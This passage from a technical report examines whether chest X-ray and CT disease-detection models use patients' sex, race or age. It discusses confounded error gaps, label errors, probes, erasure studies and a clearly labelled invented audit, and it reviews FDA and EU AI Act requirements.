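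The NIH results are a reason for caution, because men and patients over 80 had the highest underdiagnosis rates there, the reverse of the pattern elsewhere. The NIH hospital admits only patients with an illness under study at its institutes, and the test set had few images from the oldest group. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued in a reply to the study, *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, that differences between groups in disease prevalence and label quality make gaps in underdiagnosis rates hard to interpret.

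### Gaps in a model that ignores the group

Age differences between racial groups can by themselves produce a racial gap in error rates. Suppose a model labels 35% of young sick patients and 15% of older sick patients as healthy, perhaps because disease looks milder in the young, and race has no effect on its scores. If 25% of the sick White patients and 40% of the sick Black patients are young, the underdiagnosis rates are 20% for White patients and 23% for Black patients. These match the rates that Glocker and colleagues measured on CheXpert.

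The mix of diseases can have the same effect. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the patients their networks underdiagnosed were more likely than other sick patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have an effusion, so some conditions are evidently easier to miss. On CheXpert, effusion appears in about 45% of White patients' abnormal X-rays and 37% of Black patients'. If a model missed 10% of X-rays with effusion and 30% of the other abnormal ones, regardless of the patient's race, it would underdiagnose 21% of White patients and 23% of Black patients.

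Image quality and how a disease presents can make the task harder in one group. Petersen and colleagues give the example of breast or fat tissue obscuring what the radiograph is meant to show. A good model should be less confident about such images, and its AUROC will be lower in the group that has more of them.

Prevalence affects some error measures but not others. The true and false positive rates are each calculated within one diagnosis, so adding healthy patients to a group changes neither, provided the model, the threshold and the kinds of patient stay the same. It does change the false discovery rate, which for "no finding" is the share of patients called healthy who are actually sick. With a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.20 in both groups, the false discovery rate is 37% in a group where 30% of X-rays are clear and 14% in a group where 60% are. Which group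 seems worse off can also depend on the measure. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the false discovery rate tended to favour women over men and younger patients over older ones, although women and younger patients had mostly fared worse on underdiagnosis.

Pooling patients from different hospitals can also create a gap. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) trained 117 linear disease heads, one for each of 13 findings on each of nine frozen backbones. When they pooled test patients from several hospitals, AUROC differed significantly by race in 40 of the 117 models. It did not differ significantly in any model within the Boston hospital or within Stanford. All of the Hispanic patients in the race comparison came from Boston and most of the Asian patients came from Stanford, so comparing those two groups largely meant comparing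 hospitals.

### Balancing the test patients

Glocker and colleagues tried to remove some of these differences by randomly resampling their test sets, with replacement, so that the racial groups matched in size, age and disease prevalence. They then measured the same networks again. In each cell, the original result comes before the arrow and the balanced one after it.

| Measure | White | Asian | Black |
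|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, "no finding", false positive rate | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.23 → 0.20 |
| CheXpert, effusion, true positive rate | 0.77 → 0.78 | 0.78 → 0.80 | 0.71 → 0.72 |
| CheXpert, effusion, false positive rate | 0.21 → 0.21 | 0.19 → 0.21 | 0.16 → 0.18 |
| CheXpert, effusion, AUROC | 0.86 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.88 | 0.86 → 0.85 |
| MIMIC-CXR, "no finding", false positive rate | 0.19 → 0.20 | 0.17 → 0.19 | 0.25 → 0.21 |
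| MIMIC-CXR, effusion, true positive rate | 0.84 → 0.85 | 0.84 → 0.82 | 0.79 → 0.80 |
| MIMIC-CXR, effusion, AUROC | 0.89 → 0.89 | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.91 → 0.90 |

Balancing removed the underdiagnosis gap on CheXpert and most of it on MIMIC-CXR. Glocker and colleagues infer that the CheXpert gap came mainly from differences between the groups of test patients, not from a bias in the model. That is a fair reading for race. But matching on age removes any part of a race gap that comes from age differences between the groups, including any part that exists because the model uses age, so the result is no evidence that age is unused.

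The gaps remained for effusion. Glocker and colleagues conclude that the models are worse at detecting effusion in Black patients, but the evidence comes only from CheXpert, where the AUROC for Black patients was 0.02 to 0.03 lower than for the other groups. On MIMIC-CXR, it was as high as for any other group. In both datasets, Black patients had a lower true positive rate and a lower false positive rate, as would happen if the models gave them lower scores whether or not they had effusion.

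The balanced results are also less certain than they look. The CheXpert test set has 2,746 scans from 879 Black patients, and redrawing them duplicates scans without adding patients. Yet the confidence interval for Black patients' true positive rate for "no finding" narrowed from 0.80–0.88 to 0.80–0.82. Balancing by race also opened a gap between the sexes, whom the researchers had not matched. The AUROC for "no finding" on CheXpert was 0.87 for both sexes before balancing, and 0.87 for women and 0.89 for men afterwards, although the network had not changed.

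Glocker and colleagues also tested the Boston network on Stanford patients and the Stanford network on Boston patients. The gaps hardly changed. Among Stanford patients with effusion, the Stanford network detected 77% of White and 71% of Black cases, and the Boston network detected 74% and 69%. Glocker and colleagues take this as a sign that the gaps come from the test patients. It is weak evidence, because effusion labels are less common among Black patients at both hospitals, so both networks could have learned to lower Black patients' scores. A network that learned to do this in Boston would also do it at Stanford.

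### Errors in the labels

Resampling can match groups only on what the dataset records, so the groups may still differ in disease severity or image quality. Above all, resampling cannot correct wrong labels. Glocker and colleagues say that would require experts to annotate the images again.

Wrong labels can create a gap in error rates or hide one. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients in a group have effusion, but doctors overlook 75 of them and record them as healthy. These 75 cases have an appearance that the doctors recognise in everyone else. One model ignores the group and flags 80% of the patients who have effusion and 20% of those who don't. Another model has learned from the labels to treat the overlooked cases as healthy in this group only, so it flags just 20% of those cases. In the comparison group, where the labels are right, both models have a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false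 positive rate of 0.20.

| Model | True positive rate by the labels | False positive rate by the labels | Actual true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the group | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| Has learned the doctors' omissions | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

The model that ignores the group has a gap in false positives when measured against the labels, while the model that uses the group has none. Balancing the recorded prevalence would not change this, because these rates are calculated within each recorded diagnosis. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues acknowledge that their labels, which come from clinical records, may have this kind of bias. They add that nobody had tested how well the programs that extract labels from reports work for different groups of patients.

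To reproduce a bias against one group, a network has to be able to recognise its members, or at least something that goes with membership. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, start from an identity in probability:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, a) · P(a | x)

Here x is the image, y the label and a the group, and the sum runs over the groups. The last factor expresses how well the group can be inferred from the image, which the paper calls subgroup separability. When separability is high, the network can learn a different relation between image and label for each group, but when it is low, the network can learn only the average relation across groups.

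Suppose two groups are the same size, and a quarter of the sick patients in group B are labeled healthy. Some X-rays indicate a 60% chance of disease in either group. If the network can tell the groups apart, it learns 60% for group A and 45% for group B, so with a threshold of 50% it flags these X-rays only in group A. If it can't, it learns the average, 52.5%, and flags them in both groups. For X-rays that indicate a 55% chance of disease, the average is about 48%, so a network that can't tell the groups apart misses sick patients in both. The bad labels then harm both groups equally, and comparing the groups' error rates would not reveal the harm.

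Jones and colleagues tested this on 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. The AUROC of a network trained to identify a patient's group ranged from 0.642, for sex in photographs of the retina, to 0.986, for sex in MIMIC-CXR. For each combination, they relabeled a random 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, trained ten disease networks on the altered labels and ten on the original ones, and tested them all on unaltered labels. The easier the groups were to tell apart, the more accuracy fell in the mislabeled group, while the other group was mostly unaffected. Accuracy did not fall significantly in any combination where the AUROC for identifying the group was below 0.9.

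This is better evidence of use than a gap measured on a single model. Both sets of networks were tested on the same patients, so neither age mix nor image quality can explain the additional errors. The networks must have responded to the group or to something closely tied to it. The role of separability is less certain. All six combinations above 0.9 are chest X-rays, and all five below it are skin or retinal images, so the kind of image or the size of the dataset may account for some of the difference. Separability also makes separate treatment possible but does not guarantee it. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes a network trained on separable groups as "free to learn and use" a separate mapping for each.

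### A shift in scores that AUROC barely registers

AUROC changes little when a model shifts one group's scores, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose two groups have the same size and prevalence. In both, healthy patients' scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and sick patients' scores are normally distributed with mean 1 and the same standard deviation. Suppose a constant c is then subtracted from every score in one group, while the threshold stays at 0.5.

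| Amount subtracted (c) | AUROC within the group | AUROC over both groups | True positive rate in the group | False positive rate in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | 0.760 | 0.758 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.760 | 0.751 | 0.46 | 0.14 |

With c = 0.3, the model misses an additional 11 of every 100 sick patients in that group, and the overall AUROC falls by 0.002. To see why it falls so little, split the sick–healthy pairs by group. Half the pairs come from a single group, and the shift does not affect them. In a quarter of them, the sick patient has the lowered score and is harder to rank correctly. In the remaining quarter the healthy patient has the lowered score, which makes the ranking easier and nearly cancels the damage. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the overall AUROC is

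½Φ(1/√2) + ¼Φ((1 − c)/√2) + ¼Φ((1 + c)/√2)

A small shift c lowers AUROC by about 0.027c² and the true positive rate by about 0.35c. Halving the shift therefore halves the drop in the true positive rate but cuts the drop in AUROC to a quarter.

If the model subtracted 0.3 because of the patient's group, it used the group. But a model that ignores the group would give the same scores if, say, the scanner at one clinic made that group's lungs look slightly clearer. In that case, a model that used the group to add the 0.3 back would have equal error rates. So neither equal nor unequal error rates show whether a model uses the attribute.

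Real models often have this pattern. Lotfinia and colleagues gave each of their 117 models one threshold for all patients. At the Boston hospital, the false positive rate differed significantly by race in 107 of them. The median difference between the highest and lowest groups was 12 percentage points, while chance alone would produce about 4. At Stanford, the rate differed significantly in 54 models, with a median difference of 6 points. In 60 of the Boston models, the group with the lowest false positive rate also had the lowest true positive rate, about twice as many as expected if the two rates were unrelated.

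For example, among Boston patients under 40, the models flagged a median of 13% of healthy Hispanic patients and 28% of healthy White patients. They detected the finding in 50% of the Hispanic patients who had it and 70% of the White patients who did.

The lack of significant AUROC differences within either hospital is less informative. In Boston, a difference typically had to exceed 0.08 to be significant, so a moderate one could easily have gone unnoticed. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients of the same age band, imaged from the same view at the same hospital, false positive rates still differed by race in 88 models. Age and view are therefore unlikely to explain the differences fully, but severity, label errors and the use of race all remain possible explanations. The pattern held even for a backbone with random weights, so it evidently doesn't depend on training a backbone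 to recognise race. However, random weights preserve some race information that the disease head could use.

### Why the two erasure studies seem to disagree

The score shift helps reconcile two results from 2026. Kim and colleagues found that removing sex or race from frozen embeddings had almost no effect on prediction. Askari and Golnari found that erasing sex, race and age together shrank the underdiagnosis gap for patients under 40 by two thirds with one backbone and by a quarter with another.

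The two studies disagree much less when compared on the same attribute. In the study by Kim and colleagues, removing age lowered AUROC by about as much as erasing sex, race and age together did in the study by Askari and Golnari. Sex did not seem to matter much in either study. Both provide little evidence on race, because Kim and colleagues measured its effect by AUROC and the change Askari and Golnari observed was inconclusive.

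The choice of measure explains most of what is left. Suppose that the underdiagnosis rate among patients aged 60 to 80, the reference group, is 0.20 both before and after erasure, and that "no finding" scores among sick patients are normally distributed with equal spread. The larger of the two changes, in which the gap fell from 0.167 to 0.054, then means that young patients' scores averaged 0.50 standard deviations above the reference group's before erasure and 0.18 above it afterwards. The difference between the groups shrank by about 0.3 standard deviations. A shift of that size changed AUROC by 0.002 in the example, which would be easy to dismiss in a table of AUROCs.

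Kim and colleagues calculated error rates at a threshold. The gaps in false positive rate between age groups and between racial groups were 0.14 to 0.17, compared with 0.05 to 0.07 in AUROC. But they used AUROC within each group to test whether removing attributes narrowed the gaps, and a uniform shift in a group's scores does not change its AUROC.

*Benchmarking Multimodal Clinical Foundation Models to Reveal Significant Demographic Disparities* found a similar combination in chest CT scans. The models underdiagnosed 63 to 80% of patients aged 18 to 40, compared with 31 to 41% of those aged 75 to 90. Adversarial training against age cut the gap for one backbone from 0.333 to 0.069 and lowered AUROC by only 0.011. The method did not work reliably with BiomedCLIP, one of the backbones in both X-ray studies.

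The two X-ray studies differ in other ways that could matter:

| | Kim and colleagues | Askari and Golnari |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Boston (MIMIC-CXR) | Stanford (CheXpert) |
| Head | Linear | One hidden layer |
| Labels | Ten findings, without "no finding" | All 14 labels, with underdiagnosis measured on "no finding" |
| Finding not mentioned in the report | Left out | Counted as absent |
| Attributes removed | Mostly one at a time | Sex, race and age together |

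The type of head probably does not explain the larger effect. A head with a hidden layer can use the nonlinear traces of age that linear erasure leaves, so erasure should change its output less. The choice of patients is harder to rule out. Askari and Golnari measured gaps on the NIH X-rays without erasing anything. They found smaller age gaps that followed a different pattern, and declined to combine the two datasets. Separating the effects of dataset and measure would require erasing age from the Boston embeddings and reporting error rates at a fixed threshold. Even that would not prove that the original heads used age, since linear erasure can narrow a gap in a head that does not use age.

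### Whether a model without group information would be fair

If gaps are such an unreliable guide, it may seem safer to require that the embedding contain no information about the group. Petersen and colleagues argue that this is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. They assume that the backbone and head are fixed functions, that neither receives the group as an input, and that one threshold applies to everyone. An embedding z then carries no information about the group a if its distribution is the same in every group:

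p(z) = p(z | a)

Because the disease score depends only on z, the scores must also have the same distribution in every group, so the model must flag the same share of each. If prevalence differs between groups, this causes errors. If the effusion labels in the MIMIC-CXR sample are right (27% of scans from White patients, 16% from Black patients), a model that flags 20% of each group must miss effusions in at least 7% of all scans from White patients and wrongly flag at least 4% of those from Black patients. Petersen and colleagues cite a general theorem that when a model flags equal shares of two groups, their error rates must add up to at least the difference in prevalence.

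A less demanding rule is to require equal distributions only among patients with the same diagnosis y:

p(z | y) = p(z | y, a)

This rule allows for differences in prevalence and guarantees equal true and false positive rates. But when prevalence differs, a score that satisfies it generally can't also be calibrated within each group. The rule also doesn't account for differences among patients who share a diagnosis, so, as Petersen and colleagues point out, a model may have to use group membership to satisfy it.

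Suppose the severity of a disease is spread evenly between 2 and 4 among the sick patients in group A, and between 3 and 5 among those in group B. A model that measures severity correctly and flags everyone above 3 detects half of the sick patients in group A and all of them in group B, so its error rates are unequal even though it does not use the group. A probe could also tell the groups apart to some extent. The backbone could make the distributions equal by subtracting 1 from the severity of everyone in group B. The model would then detect half of the sick patients in each group, and no probe could find the group among them. But the model would now be using the group, because it would flag a patient in group A with a severity of 3.5 and miss a patient in group B with the same severity.

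The claim that removing group information from an embedding is not sufficient for fairness is the more secure one, since it depends only on some difference in how a disease appears in the two groups. The claim that removing it isn't necessary depends on differences in prevalence being real. They certainly are for breast cancer in men and women, but a recorded difference between racial groups may partly reflect missed diagnoses, and equalising the model's output would then reduce accuracy less than the labels suggest. Both claims concern embeddings with all group information removed. Petersen and colleagues accept that milder methods, which only discourage a network from encoding more about the group than it needs, may be useful.

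Petersen and colleagues think the real worry is about patients with similar bodies who receive different predictions because of their group. This is close to this report's definition of use. However, it is hard to decide what should stay fixed when the attribute changes. Sex at birth affects the shape of the torso, the size of the organs, the distribution of tissue and how some diseases appear. Changing all of these to make a woman's X-ray look like a man's would bring back the requirement of equal distributions within each diagnosis, with the same drawbacks. Changing only some of them requires a causal account of how sex affects the image, and Petersen and colleagues knew of no medical imaging study that had made such selective changes.

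## What a bias audit of a disease-detection model can conclude

An auditor of a disease-detection model can use seven kinds of test, but none of them alone can establish that the model uses sex, race or age. In the table, a positive result means that a probe succeeds, that scores or accuracy change, or that error rates differ between groups. For resampled error rates, it means that the rates still differ after matching.

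| Test | What a positive result supports | What a negative result supports | Commonest misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the disease model | This layer holds the attribute or a correlate of it | This kind of probe, with this many patients, cannot find it in this layer | Success means that the model uses the attribute |
| Probe on an untrained backbone | The signal passes through the network without any training | Any signal in the trained network probably owes something to training | If training added nothing, the head ignores the attribute |
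| Fixed-head ablation | The existing head responds to what the erasure removed | The head does not respond to what the erasure removed | The erasure removed only the attribute |
| Retrained-head ablation | A new head cannot fully replace what the erasure removed | A new head can do as well without it | The original head did not use the attribute |
| Image counterfactual | The network responds to the edit | The network does not respond to this particular edit | The edit changed only the attribute |
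| Subgroup error rates | The model serves these groups unequally, by these labels and at this threshold | Any gap is too small to detect in these patients | A gap proves use, and equal rates disprove it |
| Resampled error rates | The matched characteristics do not fully explain the gap | They may explain it | A gap that disappears clears the model |

### An audit in six steps, with an invented model

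An audit should start with the errors that affect patients and then look for their causes. The following example and its results are invented. A hospital wants to know whether a model that detects pleural effusion uses race in its predictions. The model has a DenseNet-121 backbone and a head with one hidden layer. The hospital has tested it on one X-ray each from 18,000 White and 10,000 Black patients.

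Kim and colleagues suggest starting with the attributes that have the highest odds ratios with the finding at the hospital in question. Here 25% of the White patients and 15% of the Black patients have an effusion, which gives an odds ratio of 1.9, so race is a sensible candidate. They intend the ratios to show what to examine first, not where to intervene, and advise recalculating them for each hospital. Attributes with low ratios should still be audited, because error rates can differ between groups even when the attribute is not associated with the disease.

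The auditors first compare error rates at the threshold the hospital uses. The model detects 80% of effusions in White patients and 68% in Black patients, a difference of 12 percentage points (confidence interval 9 to 15). It wrongly flags 20% of White patients without an effusion and 14% of Black patients without one. Both rates are lower for Black patients, as they would be if the model shifted their scores downwards. The AUROCs are similar (0.88 and 0.86), so comparing them alone would have given the auditors little sign of these differences.

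Auditors also count the X-rays that the software rejects as unreadable. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance from the US regulator of medical devices, warns that a quality filter may discard difficult cases instead of poor images, which makes the results on the remaining images look better. A filter that rejects more X-rays from one group could therefore hide a gap in performance between groups.

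Next, the auditors correct for case mix. According to the radiologists' reports, Black patients at this hospital tend to have smaller effusions, which are harder to see.

| Size of effusion | White patients | Detected | Black patients | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3,000 | 90% | 600 | 86% |
| Small | 1,500 | 60% | 900 | 56% |
| All | 4,500 | 80% | 1,500 | 68% |

If the White patients' effusions had the same mix of sizes as the Black patients' effusions, the model would detect 72% of them. Size accounts for 8 points of the 12-point gap in detection, leaving 4 (confidence interval 1 to 7). Also matching patients on age and X-ray view does not change the remaining gap. Among patients without an effusion, matching on age and view reduces the gap in false positives from 6 points to 4.

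The 8-point gap still matters to patients. The model misses four in ten small effusions in White patients and slightly more in Black patients, who have more small effusions. Finding a cause other than the network's use of race does not make these misses acceptable.

The auditors then have radiologists check the labels without seeing the patient's race or the model's score. The radiologists reread 500 X-rays from each group that were labelled as showing an effusion, and reject 4% of the labels for White patients and 5% for Black patients. A false effusion label lowers the measured detection rate, because the model seldom flags a patient without an effusion. For false labels to explain the remaining 4-point gap, their share would have to be about 7 points higher among Black patients. The radiologists find a difference of 1 point, with a confidence interval that reaches 3.6 points, so false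 labels can explain at most about half of the gap. They also reread 500 X-rays from each group that were labelled as free of effusion, and find about 1% of those labels wrong in both groups.

Fourth, a linear probe predicts race from the model's embedding with an AUROC of 0.80. The same kind of probe reaches 0.79 on a backbone trained only on everyday photographs and 0.70 on one with random weights. A classifier that receives only age, view and scanner type reaches 0.62. The embedding therefore seems to hold more race information than those three correlates provide, and training on disease added almost none of it. These results don't explain the 4 points, because they would be the same whatever head the developer had attached.

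For the ablation, the auditors keep the original head and erase race from the embedding. They do this separately for patients with no effusion, a small one and a large one, to avoid also removing evidence of disease. The matched gaps in detection and false positives both fall from 4 points to 1. As a control, the auditors erase the same number of random directions instead, and repeat this 100 times. Neither gap changes by more than half a point in any repetition.

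The head must be responding to something that distinguishes the two groups' embeddings. That could be race, but also body build or an unrecorded habit in how patients are positioned. With a linear head, the result would have added little to the matched comparison, because erasure equalises the groups' average scores whatever caused them to differ.

An auditor who trained a new head after the erasure might have seen AUROC fall by 0.001 and reported that race was irrelevant. Replacing AUROC with one threshold-based measure does not necessarily solve this problem. Kim and colleagues recalculated their removal results with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines all right and wrong decisions into one number, and again found almost no effect for sex and race. But an overall figure can stay the same while errors move from one group of patients to another. The auditors therefore report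 each group's error rates before and after erasure.

Finally, the auditors run the unchanged model at another hospital, where 20% of patients in both groups have an effusion. With patients matched as before, it detects 79% of effusions in White patients and 74% in Black patients. It wrongly flags 21% of White patients and 16% of Black patients without an effusion. The model still gives Black patients lower scores, even though effusions are no longer less common among them. The gap is therefore less likely to come from something specific to the first hospital's patients or equipment. It could still come from a difference such as body build, which would apply at both hospitals.

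The auditors find that the model misses 32% of effusions in Black patients and 20% in White patients at the first hospital. Differences in effusion size account for two thirds of this 12-point gap. Most of the rest probably comes from the head's response to information correlated with race, but the auditors cannot tell whether that information is race itself. They advise the hospital not to rely on the model to rule out small effusions in any patient. They also ask the developer to retrain it on data in which race and effusion are not associated. If the remaining 4 points then disappeared, with the same test patients and similar accuracy, that would be better evidence that the original model used race than any test on the finished model.

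### Removing demographic information as a remedy

A developer could also respond to such an audit by removing the attribute from the embedding. Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Medical AI*, did this for sex and age in CT scans from the National Lung Screening Trial, whose participants were 55 to 74 years old. A foundation model had turned each scan into an embedding of 1,408 numbers. The researchers trained one network to compress the embedding into 500 numbers from which it could reconstruct the original, and a second, adversarial network to predict sex and age from the compressed version. The first network was also trained to make the second network's predictions inaccurate. The method requires neither access to the foundation model's weights nor disease labels.

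They then trained linear classifiers on the original and the altered embeddings, using 10,299 patients for training and 2,199 others for testing.

| Measure | Original embedding | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for sex | 0.999 | 0.669 |
| Average error in predicting age | 2.7 years | 4.2 years |
| Accuracy for lung cancer within one year | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Accuracy for lung cancer within two years | 0.977 | 0.977 |

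Zheng and colleagues overstate the result for sex when they describe the demographic information as effectively eliminated. An AUROC of 0.669 is well above chance, and a nonlinear probe might recover more information about sex. The result for age is harder to judge without knowing the error from always guessing the same age. If ages were spread evenly from 55 to 74, that error would be 5 years, or less if the patients clustered at one end of the range. An error of 4.2 years may therefore mean little linear information about age was left.

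The accuracy figures are weak evidence of whether removal made the model worse at detecting cancer, because lung cancer is rare even among people in a screening trial. If 1.4% of scans came from patients who developed cancer within a year, a model that never predicted cancer would also have an accuracy of 0.986. The AUROCs for cancer are better evidence, and they rose slightly after removal. The differences between groups in true positive rate also shrank for both sex and age. The study did not test race, other diseases or patients from outside the trial.

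In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues flipped the cancer labels of a growing share of the men in the training data. The difference in true positive rate between the sexes approached 1 with the original embeddings, but never exceeded 0.046 with embeddings altered to remove sex information. Flipping women's labels gave similar results. This shows that a head can use sex in the original embeddings when the labels reward it, and that removing sex information largely prevents this. But the gap could also be small because the model, unable to tell the sexes apart, missed cancers in both.

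The best argument for removing information about sex, race or age from a model is that doing so can protect patients at hospitals whose data the developer never had. Yang and colleagues found that the chest X-ray models that encoded the least about an attribute tended to have the smallest performance gaps between groups at new hospitals.

Whether removing the attribute reduces accuracy depends on why the attribute and the disease are associated. The methods survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) distinguishes two cases. If the attribute and the disease are truly related, as sex and breast cancer are, removal may reduce clinical performance. If the relation is spurious, an unbiased model should perform about as well without the attribute. Data from a single hospital may look the same in both cases, so a developer needs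 medical knowledge or data from elsewhere to tell which applies.

Removing information from a model can also widen a gap between subgroups. When Kim and colleagues removed heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together, the subgroup gap in AUROC for pleural effusion narrowed from 0.018 to 0.006, but the gap for atelectasis widened from 0.031 to 0.038. The amount that race contributed to a model's AUROC also did not predict the size of its race gap. Removing race lowered DINOv2's AUROC by 0.0018, the joint largest drop among their six main backbones, yet DINOv2 had the smallest race gap, at 0.056. The chest X-ray DenseNet had the smallest drop (0.0011) and a gap of 0.083. Differences this small could be noise, but in either case they are not evidence that removing race will make a model fairer.

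A further cost is that removal makes later audits less informative, since a network trained to defeat probes may still use the attribute.

On balance, removing encoded demographic information from a model is easiest to justify for race, when an audit has found a gap between groups that removal narrows and the model remains accurate at a second hospital. It is hardest to justify for age, which is often sound medical evidence. In either case, the developer should judge the altered model by each group's error rates and calibration, and should keep recording patients' sex, race and age to make those measurements possible.

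### What regulators and guidelines ask for

The FDA guidance recommends that manufacturers plan their analyses in advance and generally break performance down by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, clinical site and imaging equipment. A manufacturer that makes a specific claim about a group needs enough patients in that group to support it statistically. Otherwise, reasonable numbers are enough. A small study could therefore follow the guidance and still be unable to detect a 4-point gap like the one in the invented audit.

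Several of its other recommendations match steps in that audit. Test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, and the guidance suggests that three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Manufacturers should explain how they chose thresholds, how they established the correct diagnosis, and how much the clinicians who supplied it disagreed. If some patients contributed several images, the confidence intervals should account for this.

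The guidance also warns that models "may erroneously use demographic information", or something correlated with it, because one group was more likely to have the disease in the training data. It adds that this is hard to identify in complex models. Yet its sections on data, model description and validation ask only for a description of the model's architecture, features and training, not for probes or ablations. Such a description is not evidence of what the model's embeddings encode or what its head uses.

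None of this is binding. The January 2025 document is still a draft, although Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has made finalising it a top priority for fiscal 2027.

The EU's AI Act will impose legal duties that mostly concern data. The law firm Osborne Clarke has published a marked-up version of the text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety or lead to prohibited discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. The data must be sufficiently representative and suit the setting where people will use the system. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to report performance for specific groups, but only "when appropriate".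 Neither article requires evidence about internal representations.

These duties do not apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's summary, the amendments moved the deadline to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk by their purpose, which are listed in Annex III. Medical devices generally come under the Act as products already subject to EU safety law, and the deadline for high-risk systems of that kind is now 2 August 2028.

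The duties could also change before then. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the amendments, lets the European Commission limit specific requirements of the Act where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where this applies, so it is not yet certain how much of Article 10 a maker of X-ray software will have to follow.

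An audit for race also needs records of race, which EU law treats as a special category of personal data. A new Article 4a allows providers to process such data to detect and correct bias, and the same regulation extends this permission to hospitals and others that deploy high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the processing must be strictly necessary, other data such as synthetic or anonymised records must be inadequate for the purpose, and the special category data must be deleted once the bias has been corrected. Deleting the data could make it difficult to repeat an audit after the model is updated.

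The STANDING Together recommendations, published in 2024, are voluntary and reflect an international consensus on bias in health datasets. They call for people who compile a dataset to document which groups it includes and which it leaves out, and for developers to identify in advance the groups at risk of harm and report the model's performance for each. Like the FDA's draft, they call for subgroup performance results but not for evidence about internal representations.

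A manufacturer could therefore satisfy all three without running a probe or an ablation. Leaving out probes matters little, since a probe would be expected to succeed on almost any chest X-ray model. The lack of any test for use is more serious in the FDA's case, because the agency names the use of demographic information as a risk but asks mainly for error rates, which can't show whether a model uses that information.
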